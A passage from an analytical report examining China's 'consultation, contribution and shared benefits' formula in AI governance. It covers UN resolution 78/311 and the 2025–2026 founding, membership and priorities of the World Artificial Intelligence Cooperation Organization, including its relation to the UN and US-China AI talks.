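The American text also makes it harder to trace the later resolution back to the Initiative, because it already contained the goal of closing AI divides, assistance in line with developing countries' "national needs, policies and priorities", and their "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in AI governance forums. China and other developing countries may well have pressed for these lines in March, but their presence in the July resolution does not prove that they came from the Initiative.

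The two resolutions differ more in emphasis than in principle. The American one has 17 lettered recommendations for making AI safe and fair, on matters such as testing before release, reporting of flaws, watermarks and privacy. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The Chinese-led text contains no such demand and is mostly about aid and skills. Fu described the two as complementary, with the American one "more general".

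Commentators at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, responded more favourably to the Chinese-led text. A commentary from the South Centre (2024) criticized the March resolution for failing to promote open research and open source as the best way to reduce AI's risks. In July's resolution the Assembly noted the benefits of open-source software and open models, and Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, called this "a crucial element". But the same sentence of the resolution also notes the potential risks and puts open source alongside "other methods and business models". Correa, who directs the South Centre, also credits the resolution with calling for common ethical standards and new safeguards against cyberattacks, but it calls for neither.

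### The "core essence" claim

After the adoption, a spokesperson for China's UN mission said that the resolution "fully reflects the core essence of the Global AI Governance Initiative", according to Xinhua Silk Road's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024). The spokesperson said that it also fully reflects the core essence of the Global Development Initiative, Xi's separate programme for development aid and cooperation, and called the resolution a step in putting into practice the idea of a community with a shared future.

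The spokesperson's claim is reasonable if the core of the Initiative is help for developing countries. It is much weaker if the core includes sovereignty, opposition to technology restrictions or the formula itself, because the resolution omits sovereignty and the formula and contains only a very diluted form of the opposition to restrictions. The spokesperson did not define the "core essence", so other governments had nothing definite to dispute. "Fully" is an overstatement either way, because even the Initiative's proposal on developing countries includes discussion of a UN institution for AI, which the resolution lacks.

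Xinhua's summary also overstates how closely the resolution matches the Initiative, and therefore how much of China's programme the Assembly accepted. It credits the resolution with strengthening developing countries' "representation and voice", a phrase from the Initiative, and with supporting a central UN role in "international cooperation", omitting the limiting word "development".

China still used the resolution as a mandate. In October 2024, the Chinese ambassador sent the UN Secretary-General an action plan on AI capacity-building and presented it in the covering letter as China's way of carrying out resolution 78/311.

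## From principles to an organisation, 2025 and 2026

China began to build an organisation around the formula on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Less than a year later, 29 states signed its founding agreement, which includes the formula. Unlike speeches and declarations, a treaty can bind the states that join it and set up a staff, a budget and a voting rule. WAICO is therefore the best test so far of what China means by consultation, contribution and benefits.

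### New texts and a newer translation

China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference where Li made his proposal, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The plan opens with a list of principles that includes safety, fairness and respect for sovereignty, but not the formula.

The formula appeared again on 1 September 2025 in Xi's Global Governance Initiative, a set of five principles for reforming international institutions. Xi announced the initiative in Tianjin at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group. He put the formula under multilateralism, alongside opposition to unilateral action and support for the UN's authority. The rule of law is a separate principle in the initiative, whereas the leaders at the first Belt and Road Forum had attached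 it to consultation.

The English version of Xi's initiative has a newer translation of the formula, "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, used the same words to describe WAICO after the State Council Information Office held a press conference on 17 June 2026 to present the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*.

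The older translation has three parallel terms, while the newer one makes shared benefit the purpose of the other two. The newer version is smoother English but a slightly weaker promise, since a government can consult and contribute *for* shared benefit even if the benefit never arrives. It also nearly matches the odd English phrase in the 2017 UN resolution.

Both translations are still in use. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) uses the older one in its summary of the WAICO agreement, while Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), published the same evening, uses the newer one. The ministry calls the formula a "vision" that WAICO upholds. In a treaty, a vision usually guides how members interpret their duties without creating a new one.

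### The founding of WAICO

Xi presented the proposal to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. According to Fudan University, he hoped WAICO would provide "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

Before the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join the organisation, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) listed the 29 signatories. Eight more governments signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

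| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
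| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37, but foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the number as 38 founding members at a briefing on 9 November, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). One more government had presumably signed by then.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature had approved the agreement three days before the briefing, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily (2026) reposted from Xinhua. Guo said China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government followed with a decree published on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The decree requires the Russian foreign ministry to notify China's government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. Xi had announced in July that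 WAICO was established, but in November Guo was still talking about bringing it into operation.

The agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to China Central Television's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The official summaries omit how members vote, what they pay, who chooses the organisation's head and how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. Rules on these points would let a member insist on "consultation" and "contribution".

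China Central Television reported that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and 协商共建, "consulting and building together". The last principle is close to the formula but omits "shared benefits". Sovereign equality suggests that each member will have one vote, or that members will decide by consensus, but it guarantees neither. Members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank are also sovereign equals, yet China holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority.

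### Who was consulted

China proposed the organisation and its host city a year before anyone signed. The official accounts of the founding do not name a drafting group or mention any change that another government obtained, whereas Chinese diplomats described four rounds of negotiation on the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building. Governments must have discussed the WAICO agreement privately, since ministers rarely sign treaties that their officials have not studied, and some of the founders may have won concessions. But as with the Belt and Road, there is much less evidence of "extensive consultation" than of wide attendance.

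WAICO's membership extends beyond China's closest partners. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa all have important ties with Western countries, and Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the European Union. Serbia abstained on the 2017 UN resolution that contained a version of the formula, and Pakistan and Kazakhstan did not vote, but all three have now signed an agreement that commits WAICO to the formula. Signing is a firmer form of acceptance than a General Assembly vote, though a government that wants training and technology may sign without caring much about the phrase.

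None of the 37 identified signatories is a member of the European Union, and the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea are also missing, which is not very surprising. The absence of India, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates matters more, because China presents the body as an answer to the Global South's call. The 38 founding members are also far fewer than the 140 or more states that co-sponsored China's resolution two years earlier.

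The missing countries' reasons for not joining WAICO are mostly unknown. Joining an organisation takes more than adding a name to a resolution, and some governments may be waiting to see how WAICO works before they commit. India was an unlikely founding member, having refused to attend the first Belt and Road Forum. The missing countries have not necessarily rejected WAICO, and Guo said that China hoped more would join.

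China has tried to make it easy for governments to join WAICO. China Central Television called it a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that membership would not affect a country's dealings with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. A government that buys American chips or follows European rules could therefore join with little risk. But the assurance also makes it harder to see how WAICO would govern AI, because safety rules are constraints and each member could decide for itself which ones are unnecessary.

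### Who contributes

China proposed the organisation, provided its headquarters and made most of the early pledges. In his speech on 17 July 2026, Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. He also promised AI application centres, to be run with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would promote its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries.

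These offers are useful, but they all come from China, which could have made them without founding an organisation. Joint contribution would require other members to contribute too. Russia has the clearest idea of what it might bring. Its deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Российская газета that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that active membership would help it promote Russian technology and expertise in foreign markets.

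Grigorenko's remark fits one of WAICO's three stated priorities, matching supply with demand. China Central Television described a platform through which members would combine their strengths, cooperate on technology and industry, and carry out "AI+" programmes, China's name for spreading AI through the rest of the economy. Chinese companies would probably be the main suppliers on such a platform, and a country like Laos or Lesotho would mostly be a customer. This trade can benefit the customer, but it falls short of the official definition of joint contribution, in which every party is an equal "builder".

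Smaller members could have more influence over technical standards. The RCC's notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by making systems work together and supporting open source. The RCC, a communications body to which Russia and five other founding members of WAICO belong, expects the new organisation to help form "balanced rules of the game" for countries still building their digital capacity.

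Common standards can make it easier for a country to change suppliers, but they can also favour companies whose products already meet them. The effect depends on who writes the standards. Xi mentioned standards in his 2025 proposal, but the three priorities WAICO published in July 2026 do not include them, so China may have decided to start with less contentious work.

### Who benefits

WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research and better access to AI, so that developing countries "benefit equally" (平等受益). This is one of the strongest official versions of "shared benefits", and it recalls Xi's speech to the Arab ministers in 2014. In November, Guo said more loosely that WAICO would let countries share in the opportunities and gains from AI.

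The training pledge of 1,000 places a year is modest next to that aim. If China divided the places evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight.

Open-weight models are probably worth more. Anyone can download, run and adapt their trained parameters, and the most capable of these models are Chinese. A ministry in Zambia can use one without asking permission or paying a foreign company for access, although it still needs the computers and the engineers. Countries outside WAICO benefit too, so the models are a better example of a "public good" than anything the organisation itself has offered so far.

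In October 2026, however, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for later open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) added that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

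The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. That aim is reasonable, and the exemptions are generous. People could keep using models they have already downloaded, and foreign customers could keep paying for Chinese AI online.

But the line China has drawn is awkward for capacity-building. Customers who reach a model through an interface depend on its owner, who can change the price or cut them off, while a country that runs the model on its own machines has some independence. The draft would control only the second kind of access, and only for restricted models. In its 2023 AI initiative, China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A licensing system is not necessarily either of those, and the United States restricts exports too. But Chinese officials, rather than the members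 of WAICO, would decide which of the newest Chinese technology is available to share.

### WAICO and the United Nations

China describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, yet China Economic Review reported that WAICO is an attempt to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". China's foreign ministry calls WAICO an "independent" intergovernmental organisation. Chinese officials see no conflict. WAICO's third priority is to defend the UN Charter, support the UN's role and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital technology. States often set up bodies outside the UN, and WAICO already has more than five times as many members as the G7.

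The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave the project considerable respectability by attending the signing and speaking at the conference the next day. In his speech he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Li had made much the same complaint when he proposed WAICO in 2025. But Guterres's standard of a seat for every nation is hard for WAICO to meet, since about four-fifths of the UN's members do not belong to it.

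The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, comes closer. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel is to present its annual reports at the Dialogue's meetings, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Xinhua's *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025). Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for developing countries to take a full part in shaping AI governance, and Denmark welcomed the new bodies on behalf of the European Union.

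The United States was the main opponent. It objected strongly when the Assembly approved the panel by an overwhelming vote in February 2026 (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). China can therefore fairly claim to support the UN's work on AI more than the United States does.

WAICO and the Dialogue could complement each other, with the UN hosting the debate and WAICO organising training and projects. They could also compete, because many governments have only a few officials who work on AI, and those officials may prefer the forum that offers money and technology. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, defends WAICO by arguing that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. Under-representation is WAICO's best justification. Fragmentation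 counts against it to some extent, because another organisation with partial membership adds to the problem unless it works closely with the UN. For now, China Central Television reports only that the members will "explore" cooperation with the UN and other bodies.

Other assessments from the founding members have been warm but general. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Wu (2026), in *World AI Conference*, a CGTN report, reported that international participants at the conference also welcomed WAICO. Praise from guests at an event China hosted is weak evidence, and Grigorenko's frank hope of finding customers is probably a better guide to why governments joined.

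China has meanwhile taken up some of the most sensitive questions directly with the United States. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

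The two countries have good reasons to talk alone. They build the most capable systems, and a channel for incidents has to work faster than a meeting of 38 or 193 governments can. But such talks resemble the arrangement that Li and Guterres had warned against, in which a few countries settle matters that affect everyone. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains that agreement, so other governments have no text they could hold either country to.
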